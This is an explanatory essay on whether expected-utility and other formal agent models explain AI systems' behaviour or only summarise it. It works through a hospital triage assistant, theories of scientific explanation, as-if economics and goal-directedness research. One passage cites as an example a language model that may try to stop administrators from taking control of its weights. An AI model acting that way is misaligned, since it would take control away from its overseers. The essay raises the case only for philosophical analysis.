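# Do formal models of AI agents explain behaviour or only describe it?

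## What formal models of agents are, and what it takes to explain

A formal agent model describes a system mathematically as choosing its actions by a stated rule. Under the best-known rule, each possible consequence of an action has a probability and a number for how good it is, and the agent takes the action whose consequences are best on average. Economists and statisticians developed models of this kind in the first half of the twentieth century, mainly to study how people choose under uncertainty. Artificial intelligence researchers now use the same mathematics to design programs, to train systems by scoring their actions, and to fit beliefs and preferences to the answers of language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

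Such a model can match a system's behaviour very closely, but researchers disagree about whether it also explains why the system behaves that way. Some take the beliefs and preferences in the model to be real causes. Others treat them as a compact record of choices that have other causes. The disagreement matters in practice because a record of past behaviour is useful only to the extent that the future resembles the past, whereas someone who knows why a system acts as it does can often work out what it will do when conditions change.

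### Policies, utilities and expected utility

A policy is a rule that maps everything a system has observed and done so far to its next action, or to a probability for each possible next action. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes it as π(a | h), the probability of action a after history h. No one has to have written the rule down. A thermostat and a chess program both have policies, and neither policy on its own specifies a goal or a belief.

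A utility function represents an agent's goals by assigning numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Any numbers in the right order will do for ranking outcomes, but not for comparing gambles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with an example. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the best outcome's number from 5 to 10 preserves the ranking of the four outcomes but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better. Comparing gambles therefore requires numbers that represent how far apart the outcomes are in preference, as well as their order.

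With such numbers in hand, the expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and added up:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × u(outcome)

An expected-utility maximiser takes the action for which this sum is largest. Most other formal agent models build on the same idea. In planning under partial observation, the agent acts many times in a world that it sees only through noisy signals. It keeps a probability for each hidden state of that world, revises those probabilities after every observation, and follows the policy with the highest expected utility over the whole run. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, treats every computable environment as possible and gives more weight to those that a shorter program could generate. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward, which no actual computer can finish calculating.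 Levine points out that even the ordinary planning model assumes the agent can do very demanding computations exactly. These are idealisations, assumptions that the modeller knows to be false, and philosophers disagree about whether a model that relies on them can explain anything.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Averaging is a natural way to score a gamble, but it is not the only one, and nothing so far obliges an agent to use it. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied an argument that starts from preferences alone. Their theorem concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes, and it requires an agent's preferences among lotteries to satisfy four axioms:

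- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, the order survives when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

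An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected values rank the lotteries as the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls a result a representation theorem if it shows that a function can represent any preferences that satisfy certain axioms.

The utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same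 temperatures. Saying that Bangkok "has a utility of 4" is therefore uninformative by itself, and comparing two agents' utilities can't show who cares more. The preferences do fix the ratios between differences in utility. On either scale, the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff.

The axioms rule out some patterns of choice when the outcomes are sums of money. Maurice Allais, a French economist, described a pair of choices that many people make and that no utility function over sums of money can reproduce. One of a hundred tickets will be drawn. In the first choice, people can have $2,400 for certain, or else nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many take the certain $2,400. In the second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing either way, and the options are $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 or $2,500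 on tickets 2 to 34. Here many choose the $2,500. Tickets that pay the same under both options cancel out when the expected utilities are compared, so the first preference requires 0.34 u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. It is disputed how much the axioms rule out when a modeller may redescribe the outcomes at will, since some descriptions let any policy count as maximising something.

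Two of the theorem's assumptions affect what we can learn from it about a machine. First, it assumes that the agent has preferences, and there are rival views of what a preference is. On the revealed-preference view, a preference is just a pattern in the agent's choices. Completeness then holds automatically, because an agent facing two options will end up doing one or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers and decision theorists instead regard a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. Second, the theorem takes the probabilities as given, as they are at a roulette table. The statistician Leonard Savage removed that restriction in 1954. He showed that if preferences over a rich enough set of acts obey his longer list of axioms, they determine both a utility function and a single probability function, which people usually interpret as the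 agent's desires and beliefs.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value those preferences maximise. The proof does not address how the agent arrives at its preferences, so Levine says only that the agent behaves "as if" it were maximising. Savage's theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, has the same limitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledges that an agent could satisfy Savage's axioms even if its actual beliefs and desires had little to do with the derived numbers, and that a different formula might fit both its preferences and its psychology better. It replies that if the preferences look exactly as they would if beliefs and desires of this kind had produced them, the most likely explanation is that they did.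 This inference is reasonable when there is no competing explanation, but it is weaker for artificial systems, because training may have shaped their choices directly.

### One assistant, two models

Two models of an agent can predict all the same choices but otherwise differ. In a simple example, a hospital uses an automated assistant to read patients' records and flag some patients for urgent review. Staff compare its flags with what later happened and find that it flags every patient whose true risk of a serious illness is 20% or more, and nobody below that.

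Flagging a healthy patient costs a false alarm, F. Failing to flag a sick one costs a miss, M. If p is the probability that the patient is sick, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and not flagging has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is therefore the better action when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, and the two costs balance at

p* = F / (F + M)

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to test language models, with the rule that a model should act when the probability is at or above the threshold p*. The threshold is about 9% if a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and about 91% if the false alarm costs ten times as much as the miss. Multiplying both costs by the same positive number does not change p*, which illustrates that the theorem leaves the scale of utility free.

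In the first model, which we call the accurate-belief model, the assistant's probabilities are accurate. A threshold of 20% then implies that the assistant treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, since 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

Now suppose that the assistant overrates every risk by multiplying the true odds by four, so that a true risk of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) becomes an estimate of 50% (even odds). If this assistant treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, it flags a patient whenever its own estimate reaches 50%, which happens exactly when the true risk reaches 20%. This is the inflated-belief model, and it flags exactly the same patients.

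Other combinations would produce the same flags. The flags determine only that the factor by which the odds are inflated, multiplied by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, equals 4. The odds could be doubled and a miss twice as bad as a false alarm, or the odds could be inflated eightfold and a false alarm twice as bad as a miss. Levine notes that, in general, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world-model with a goal.

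This is consistent with Savage's result, which derives a single probability function from far more preferences than the hospital has. Savage's agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including bets, and his axioms require an outcome to be worth the same whichever state it occurs in. Preferences like these would distinguish the two models. Suppose a patient's true risk is 30%, and the assistant can choose to win a prize either if the patient is sick or if a fair coin lands heads. It should choose the coin under the accurate-belief model, but the patient under the inflated-belief model, in which its estimate for this patient is about 63%. However, the assistant only flags, and its flags don't show how it would bet.

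### Describing, predicting and explaining

"It flags from 20%" is a true description of the assistant's record. Applied to tomorrow's patients, it is also a prediction, and probably a good one. But it doesn't explain why the threshold is 20% rather than 40%. Philosophers of science generally accept that a set of claims can be true and well supported and still explain nothing. *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a field guide to birds. The guide may describe a species' plumage flawlessly, but it is "merely descriptive" because it doesn't explain how the bird came to look like that. Philosophical accounts differ on what must be added to a description to make it an explanation, and three of them bear directly on agent models.

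The oldest of the three accounts, proposed by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948, holds that to explain a fact is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the deduction needs. The deduction shows that the fact was to be expected. For example, Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's current position and velocity together entail where Mars will be next year, so on this account they explain its position then.

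A flagpole example raises a problem for the proposal. From the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, anyone can deduce the length of the shadow, and the deduction seems to explain the shadow. But anyone can just as strictly deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, the same angle and the same law, and nobody thinks that a pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow. Both deductions meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions. The usual diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round, and that deduction does not distinguish cause from effect.

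Agent models fit this account poorly even apart from the flagpole problem. Either model of the assistant, combined with the rule "minimise expected cost", entails every flag. Since the premises of an explanation must be true, at most one of the two deductions can qualify, but we cannot tell which from the flags. Philosophers also dispute whether principles of rational choice, such as this rule, count as laws, since they have exceptions. And fitting a cost ratio to recorded flags infers a cause from its effects, like calculating a flagpole's height from its shadow. This is a reasonable way to estimate the ratio, provided the assistant actually has one.

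James Woodward, a philosopher of science, bases explanation on causes, which he defines by what happens under an intervention, a change that someone makes to one factor from outside while leaving the others alone. If C causes E, then changing C in the right way should be a way of changing E, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. An explanation therefore goes beyond showing that the outcome was to be expected and answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses the example of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Coulomb's law and the distribution of charge give the strength of the field, and also the field there would be if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a plane. The colour of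 the wire is not part of the explanation, because repainting it would not change the field. Woodward's account also gives the right answer for the flagpole, because lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a second lamp does not change the pole.

Few such relationships hold under every change. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, until it is stretched too far and breaks, so the proportionality explains the spring's behaviour only within a range. Levine's example, a thermostat, is closer to an agent. "It pursues a set temperature" describes the thermostat very well while it controls a heater. If its output were connected to an air conditioner instead, it would chill the room, and the colder the room got, the more cooling it would trigger. The goal description therefore holds only under the original wiring.

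A similar test can distinguish the two models of the assistant. The test replaces the assistant's own probability estimates with the true probabilities and changes nothing else. If the accurate-belief model is right, the assistant still flags at 20% and above, because its estimates were already correct. If the inflated-belief model is right, it flags only at 50% and above, because it now uses correct probabilities and treats a false flag and a missed one as equally bad.

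| True risk | Estimate in the inflated-belief model | Choice before, under both models | With true probabilities: accurate-belief model | With true probabilities: inflated-belief model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | no flag | no flag | no flag |
| 20% | 50% | flag | flag | no flag |
| 30% | 63% | flag | flag | no flag |
| 60% | 86% | flag | flag | flag |

Once the assistant has the true probabilities, its decision on every patient between 20% and 50% is evidence about what its choices depend on. Both models described the earlier choices and would have predicted more like them, but at most one explains them, because at most one is right about what they depended on. Possibly neither is right. An assistant that had copied a 20% cut-off from past clinicians, without representing any costs, would also keep flagging from 20% once it had the true probabilities. A second intervention, on the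 costs, is needed to tell that assistant apart from one that weighs the costs four to one.

All this assumes that a tester can change the probabilities without changing the costs, a condition philosophers call modularity. That condition can fail. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues held the evidence about each case fixed and varied only the stated costs and the wording of the decision. The small language models they tested, before any further training, shifted their stated probabilities once payoffs appeared, and also acted against the probabilities they had just stated. A tester cannot change such a system's "beliefs" and "costs" independently.

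Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested a real counterpart of the hospital example. They gave language models written emergency cases and asked in separate queries for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. From the two sets of answers they worked out which relative weights on missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals best fitted each model's decisions. They started from ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that in an earlier study had caught only about 48% of true emergencies while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital. GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model underneath it, was good at ranking cases by urgency, which suggests that the problem was more how it weighted errors than poor diagnosis. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to treat a miss as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary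 referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

That last step is an intervention on the costs, and it is the strongest part of the evidence. It shows that a capable model can apply a cost ratio it is given. It is harder to say whether the model was already using a ratio when nobody had mentioned one. Recovering the default ratio requires assuming that the model's stated probability is the one that drives its recommendation, and the two came from separate queries. The researchers found that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would suggest at the same rate of false alarms, and they suggest that the service may not act on any single consistent utility function. The effect of the instruction also varied between models. GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratios closely, the Claude models moved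 in the right direction but by less than requested, and GPT-5-mini with minimal step-by-step reasoning hardly moved.

On a third account, an explanation must describe a mechanism, meaning parts and activities organised so that together they produce the behaviour. The textbook example is the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. Neuroscientists explain it by describing the cell membrane, the channels in it, the charged particles on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. A clinical trial can show that a drug brings about recovery, which satisfies Woodward's condition, without showing how the drug works. A mechanistic explanation of the assistant would have to identify something inside it that represents the estimate of risk, something that represents how serious each kind of error is relative to the others, and the step that combines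 the two. If the assistant had only copied its cut-off, looking for these parts would show straight away that the second was missing.

### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to separate such demands. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute for the task. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr used a cash register as an example. It computes sums because addition is the appropriate way to combine prices. It may add digit by digit with a carry, and it may store the digits on metal wheels or in electronic circuits. It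 would compute the same sums with a different algorithm or different hardware.

Expected-utility models belong most naturally to the computational level. They give the best action for a certain purpose, but not the steps for reaching it. For some purposes they therefore do not compete with mechanistic accounts, but the hospital example shows that this is not always so. The two models there are identical as functions from a patient's record to a flag, so they cannot be told apart at the computational level if that level is understood as the function alone. They differ in the quantities between record and flag, which is a difference in the algorithm. The statement that the assistant flags from 20% because it weighs misses four times as heavily as false alarms is therefore a claim about the algorithm, even though it uses the vocabulary of the computational level.

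### What there is to explain

People often argue unproductively about agent models because they are explaining different things. Philosophers call the fact to be explained the explanandum, and for an artificial agent there are at least three candidates.

One thing to explain is a single act, such as why the assistant flagged this patient on Tuesday morning. "Because her risk was 30% and it flags patients at 20% or above" is a fair answer. It fits the act into a known pattern and shows that a risk below 20% would have made a difference. Staff who want to know whether to hurry may need nothing more.

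The pattern itself also needs explaining. "It flags from 20%" cannot explain why the assistant flags from 20%. The two models can offer an explanation because each derives the threshold from something else, and for this question it matters which of them is right.

Explaining why the assistant has that policy and not some other requires looking at its history, including the records it learned from, how its developers scored it, and which versions they kept. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, drew a related distinction between tracing the causes that led up to something and describing the inner workings that make it what it is. Levine's reason for expecting expected-utility models to fit at all is also historical. An agent with circular preferences will pay to trade its way round the circle and end up poorer than it began, so competition may eliminate such agents, and those that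 remain will look like maximisers whether or not anyone designed them that way.

The history of a system does not settle its inner workings, though. Most AI agents today go through reinforcement learning, in which developers score actions with a numerical reward and adjust the system towards higher scores. Levine warns that it is often wrong to treat this reward as the finished system's utility function, especially where the conditions of use differ from those of training. Suppose the assistant's developers penalised a missed illness four times as heavily as a false alarm. A system with accurate beliefs that weighed the two errors in the same way would have earned the best possible score. So would a system that overestimated the odds of illness fourfold and weighed the errors equally, because the developers scored only the flags. The penalties therefore explain why the threshold is at 20%,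 but not which of the two systems the hospital has.

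## The view that the models only summarise behaviour

On the as-if reading, the accurate-belief and inflated-belief models of the hospital's assistant both summarise the same record of flags, and neither is a claim about how the assistant gets from a patient's file to a flag. The assistant behaves as though either were true, so it makes no sense to ask which model is right. Economists developed this position from the 1930s onwards, largely in response to the complaint that people do not make decisions the way economic models describe.

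### From revealed preference to "mindless economics"

In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern economic analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Nobody could observe utility, so he proposed to start from purchases. Suppose a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B. Her purchase reveals a preference for A. If prices then change and she buys B when she could still afford A, her choices are inconsistent. The theory rules this out, and anyone with her receipts and the price lists can check whether it happens without asking what she thinks or feels. In *New theory*, Wong quotes Samuelson's claim from later that year that a theory built this way included everything in the older one. If so, the concept of utility had added nothing that could be observed in purchases.

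Samuelson may not have drawn that conclusion. Moscati (2019) argues in *Not a behaviorist* that by mid-1938 Samuelson favoured a utility function that only ranks outcomes, and that he did not want to rid economics of utility.

Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of the as-if reading in a 1953 essay. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later book about the essay, ranks it as the most cited and most controversial writing on method in twentieth-century economics. Friedman's opponents had asked business people how they set prices and output, and the answers did not resemble the calculations in the textbooks. Friedman thought this was irrelevant. In his example, an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the equations of motion and could solve them in his head. He doesn't do this, and he may be unable to explain how he picks his shots, but a theory that assumes he does will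 still predict the shots well.

Friedman's other example was the leaves on a tree, which are arranged as if each one sought as much sunlight as its neighbours allowed. This hypothesis correctly implies that leaves are usually denser on the south side, and less so where something shades that side. A list of rules could replace it, giving the expected density for a tree in an open field, for a tree on a northern slope, and so on. The list would never end, and "the leaves seek sunlight" summarises all of it. Friedman counted this compactness as a merit, and it is the best reason to want such a model even if nothing in a leaf corresponds to seeking.

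He also argued that selection gives us reason to expect the summary to hold. A player who could not roughly match the equations' results would not be an expert, and a firm that strays far from the most profitable course tends to run out of money. Habit or luck could produce the behaviour just as well as calculation. Much the same is true of AI systems, since training keeps the versions that score well, however they do it.

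*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) takes the most uncompromising position, in response to neuroeconomists, who use brain measurements to study choice. Its central reply, as given in talk slides titled *The idea of neuroeconomics*, is that evidence about the brain cannot refute a model that assumes nothing about the brain. Econlib (2006) grants the principle, adding that a discovery about cats could hardly disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to defining economics so that psychology can never bear on it. They did not object to economists borrowing ideas from psychology (quoted in Noahpinion, 2015), but they rejected using brain data to test economic models. In their view, a model should include what affects which option people choose, such as prices and incomes, and leave out what affects only how they choose it.

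Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish three claims within this position. The claim about evidence is that only choices can test an economic theory. The claim about content is that a theory consists of its implications for choice, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory. The claim about method is that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

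### The argument in steps

The claim about content is the one that makes a utility function a mere summary. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Representation theorems derive a utility function from preferences, which on the revealed-preference view are patterns of choice.
2. Anyone who fits a utility function to a system fits it to choices, and tests it against more choices.
3. A theory has no content beyond what its evidence could bear on.
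4. So a utility function has no content beyond the choices it represents.

The case for the third step starts from the accepted point that the scale of a utility function is only notation, because no choice depends on it. The as-if reader treats every other difference that leaves choices unchanged as notation too. Researchers who do this avoid much argument over questions that no observation could settle.

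The as-if reader can also consider choices that nobody has recorded. The two models of the assistant predict different choices between betting on a patient's illness and betting on a coin, so they are different theories of an assistant that can bet. But as long as the hospital's assistant can only flag, "accurate beliefs, unequal costs" and "inflated beliefs, equal costs" are two ways of writing the same policy.

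The third step is the easiest to deny. Dietrich and List reply that the evidence for a theory is distinct from its content. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that Gul and Pesendorfer misdescribe their own field, because standard economics already has content that no procedure for eliciting choices could reveal. If Schipper is right, economists who adopted the strict doctrine would have to give up some of the theory they meant to protect.

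### Goals in the eye of the beholder

In August 2025, Rajcic and Søgaard made a version of this argument about AI systems in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Researchers had proposed scoring how goal-directed a system is according to how well one can predict its actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system, not an objective property of the system. Their running example is a mouse in a grid with a piece of cheese, and their AI example is a language model that may be trying to stop administrators from taking control of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

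The main difficulty for these models is granularity. One description of a goal may list conditions p₁ to pₙ that the outcome must meet, and another may add a further condition, pₙ₊₁. For example, a mouse that heads straight for the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. It may want to eat now, or to claim the cheese and eat later. In a grid with a single piece of cheese, all these goals predict the mouse's path equally well, so the modeller has to choose which one gets the score.

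Other choices by the modeller matter too. If a second mouse wants the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Calculating these moves soon becomes impractical, so to get a score the modeller has to assume in advance either that the mice are cooperating or that they are competing.

Granularity shows that a score is meaningless until someone specifies the alternatives it was tested against, but not that the mouse would behave the same way whichever alternative were true. An experimenter could answer many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions, such as whether the mouse would chase a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, or whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only later. Each answer eliminates some descriptions of the goal. The experimenter will never finish, because there is always another condition to add, but that is true of most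 measurement. A table's length is still a fact about the table even if a ruler marked in millimetres can't measure it to the nearest micrometre.

### The experiment on network weights

Looking for the goal inside the system might avoid these ambiguities. To test that idea, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clouds of points, but the clouds' centres and spreads differed between the tasks. A straight line could separate the clouds in either task, so training was sure to succeed. Rajcic and Søgaard then trained a classifier to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights, and tested it on networks it had not seen.

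Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, the classifier did no better than guessing. A more flexible, non-linear classifier failed as well. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because so many different weight settings can realise the same goal.

The result is less damaging to the search for goals than it may look. The classifiers failed to read the difference between the networks from their raw weights, but any difference in what two networks do must be present there, because a network's weights determine how it classifies every point. A tester could usually find out which task a network had learned by running it on points from both tasks, unless one line happened to separate both pairs of clouds.

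This is hard because many different sets of weights can compute the same function. Suppose a network has ten intermediate units between input and output. Renumbering the units moves the weights around without changing any output, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to number them. A linear network with two layers allows even more variation. It multiplies its input by one matrix, W₁, and the result by another, W₂, so its output depends only on the product W₂W₁. Infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product, and networks that start training from different random weights will generally end up with different pairs. A classifier given only the separate weights has to learn to ignore all this variation from at most 1,000 examples. If it were given the product instead, its input would be the function itself.

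Probes normally avoid the problem. Researchers usually train a probe on the activations of a single network, meaning its internal activity as it processes many different inputs. Whatever carries a quantity in that network stays in the same place from one input to the next. The experiment did not test such probes. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their result might reflect the patterns their classifiers tended to find, although they take the failure of both kinds of classifier as a sign of something deeper. It is also a stretch to call sorting points a goal, since these networks take no actions and pursue nothing.

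The experiment counts against a universal goal detector, a simple device that could identify any network's goal from its weights. It does not weaken the claim that one particular assistant contains an estimate of risk.

Rajcic and Søgaard also make an argument that does not depend on the experiment. A mouse may reliably find cheese while looking only for something yellow. Its goal then depends partly on what is yellow in its surroundings, and nobody could identify the goal as cheese by examining its brain alone. They also cite a study of mice in which brain cells tracked how far the animal had progressed through a task. On their interpretation, the mice did not need to represent the goal in order to reach it. This supports the view that a goal description may correspond to nothing inside the agent. But the evidence came from brain recordings, which reveal more about how the mice reached their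 goals than the goal description does.

For AI safety, Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how groups of agents behave in realistic simulations, without trying to define or detect the agents' goals. They acknowledge that the way people use AI agents keeps changing, so a simulation of current uses may not be informative about later ones.

### Looking under the hood

The best-known reply to Friedman, Hausman's *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992), starts from that weakness. Hausman grants for the sake of argument that a good theory predicts what it was meant to predict. Friedman seemed to infer that these predictions are the only test of a theory, so the realism of its assumptions doesn't matter. Hausman compares this with buying a used car. A good used car drives safely, cheaply and comfortably, but it doesn't follow that a road test is the only way to assess one, or that a mechanic can learn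 nothing useful by opening the hood.

A road test samples a small part of the car's performance, and the buyer cares about the rest. If the buyer could test all future driving, there would be no point in looking at the engine. Likewise, people need theories most where they don't yet know whether the predictions are right. Examining the parts matters especially when someone wants to use the car or the theory in new circumstances, or when it has broken down. Hausman adds that there is still a point in studying a computer program's code after the program has succeeded in a few cases.

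bcmullins (2020), in *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning*, applies this to statistical models. Two models may fit the same data equally well and behave very differently at unusual inputs, because a polynomial curve can shoot off towards infinity where a decision tree stays level. Someone who knows which kind of model it is can foresee that. Someone who knows only the fit cannot.

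The as-if reader has two replies. The first is that developers can put an AI system through millions of trials, which no economist can do with an economy. Hausman himself says that examining the parts matters less when there is a long record of performance. The trials help when they resemble later use, but much less with rare or dangerous situations that nobody can rehearse safely.

The second reply is better. According to it, people should examine how a system works, but they won't find a utility function there. In the tree example, sunlight helps leaves grow, so more leaves survive where there is more sunlight. Friedman preferred this account to the one about leaves seeking sunlight, because it belongs to a more general theory that has passed more tests. It can also be used to predict when the summary will fail, for example if a disease kills the leaves on the sunny side. But it replaces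 seeking with growth and survival. Hausman's argument therefore shows that how a system works is relevant to judging a model of it, but a utility function may still only summarise what the system does.

Simon (1963), in *Testability and Approximation*, objects that the summary itself had not been checked against observation. Friedman treated it as established that firms end up at their most profitable prices and quantities, and as unimportant whether managers calculate them. Simon pointed out that nobody had observed firms ending up there. To check, an observer would have to work out the most profitable prices and quantities, which is as hard for the observer as for the firm. People can study whether managers do the calculations, and the evidence was that they do not. Arguing that competition selects for firms that maximise profit does not help, because nobody can identify those firms to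 see whether they are the ones that survive.

Simon's point applies to some AI systems more than others. It is weak for the hospital's assistant, because anyone who knows the true risk and the costs can compute the best decision. It is much stronger for an agent that runs a software project for a week, because no one knows the best way to do that, so no one can confirm from the results alone that the agent acts as if it maximised anything.

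bcmullins also reports Stanley Wong's objection that a theory valued only for its predictions leaves the question "Why?" unanswered. Someone who holds the as-if reading can agree, because on that reading such models describe behaviour and do not explain it.

### When the policy changes

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that equations fitted to past data might forecast the next few months well and still be useless for comparing government policies. Economists had been using such equations to work out what a new policy would do, which had seemed safe as long as the predictions were good. In the data, for instance, high inflation had gone with low unemployment, and some economists concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas replied that the pattern depended on what firms and workers expected. A government that raised inflation for good would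 change those expectations, and the pattern would change with them.

The hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose it hires more doctors to review flagged patients, which halves the cost of a false alarm, and gives the assistant the new costs. The rule "It flags from 20%" predicts no change. But if the assistant has accurate beliefs and weighs the costs, its threshold falls from 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, to 0.5 / (0.5 + 4), or about 11%.

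This case supports the as-if reader. If the assistant instead inflates the odds fourfold and had treated the errors as equal, it now flags when its own estimate reaches 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one in three. Those odds of 1 to 2 correspond to true odds of 1 to 8, so this threshold is also about 11%, and the two models agree again. The hospital can predict the effect of the new costs without knowing which model is right, so long as its summary takes costs as an input. Its prediction would be wrong only if the assistant had copied its cut-off and ignored costs, and the hospital could find that out by varying the costs and watching the flags. Lucas's critique counts against summaries that leave out what a system responds to, but it gives no reason to think that a better summary must describe how the system works internally.

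Lucas's remedy was to build models from the preferences and constraints of optimising agents, hoping that these would stay fixed when policies changed. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) applies the critique to that remedy. Putting an optimiser in a model does not guarantee that its fitted parameters will stay fixed. This has to be tested, and the as-if reader and the critics can agree on that.

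The as-if reader has more trouble with a different change, an update from the supplier that corrects the assistant's risk estimates and leaves everything else alone. The inflated-belief model, unlike the accurate-belief one, predicts that the assistant's threshold will then rise to 50% and that it will miss patients it used to catch. The hospital would like to know whether that will happen before it installs the update. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that the two models predict different choices after the update and so were never the same theory. But then the theory includes a claim about what the assistant would do if its estimates were corrected, and those estimates are inside the assistant. A reader who holds that the model is only about choices therefore cannot state the prediction the hospital needs.

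## The view that beliefs and utilities are causes

Mentalism is the view that the beliefs and preferences in a model of choice refer to real states of the agent, and that these states cause its behaviour. Risk estimates are an example. The hospital can ask what will happen when the supplier corrects the assistant's risk estimates only if the assistant has them. People dispute whether mentalism is true of human beings and trained neural networks, but it is true of some programs because a programmer wrote the utility or the goal into them.

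### Programs with a written utility or goal

A traditional chess engine has a function that scores each position. A simple version counts 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total from the engine's. To choose a move, the engine works through the possible continuations to a fixed depth, assumes the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the engine, and plays the move with the best score on that assumption.

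The score causes the moves in Woodward's sense. If a programmer changes only the queen's value, from 9 to 4, the engine starts giving up its queen for a rook. Modularity also holds, because the scoring function and the search are separate pieces of code. "It kept its queen because it scores a queen above a rook" is therefore an ordinary causal explanation, and anyone who can edit the program can check it.

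In a chess engine, the cause of a move is the score the engine gives to positions, not a wish to win. If a queen sacrifice wins in twelve moves and the engine searches only eight moves ahead, it will normally reject the sacrifice. We can predict this mistake if we know the score and the search depth, but not if we know only that the engine "wants to win". Many current engines compute the score with a trained neural network. The score is still a cause in these engines, because the search ranks moves by it, but nobody wrote down what makes a position score well.

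An agent's goal can also be written as a sentence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents in *AI Wellbeing*. These are programs that store text in files and feed it to a language model before the agent acts. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program adds what the resident observes to a running record, and the language model picks out the important entries and drafts a plan for the day. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

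Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have beliefs and desires on most philosophical theories. Some of these theories, like Dennett's, require only that beliefs and desires make good sense of the behaviour. Jerry Fodor's stricter theory requires internal states that have meaning and causal powers, and that mostly behave as common sense expects of beliefs and desires. A sentence in the agent's record has a meaning, and its presence there affects what the agent does. An experimenter could check this effect by deleting the party from the description and running the simulation again.

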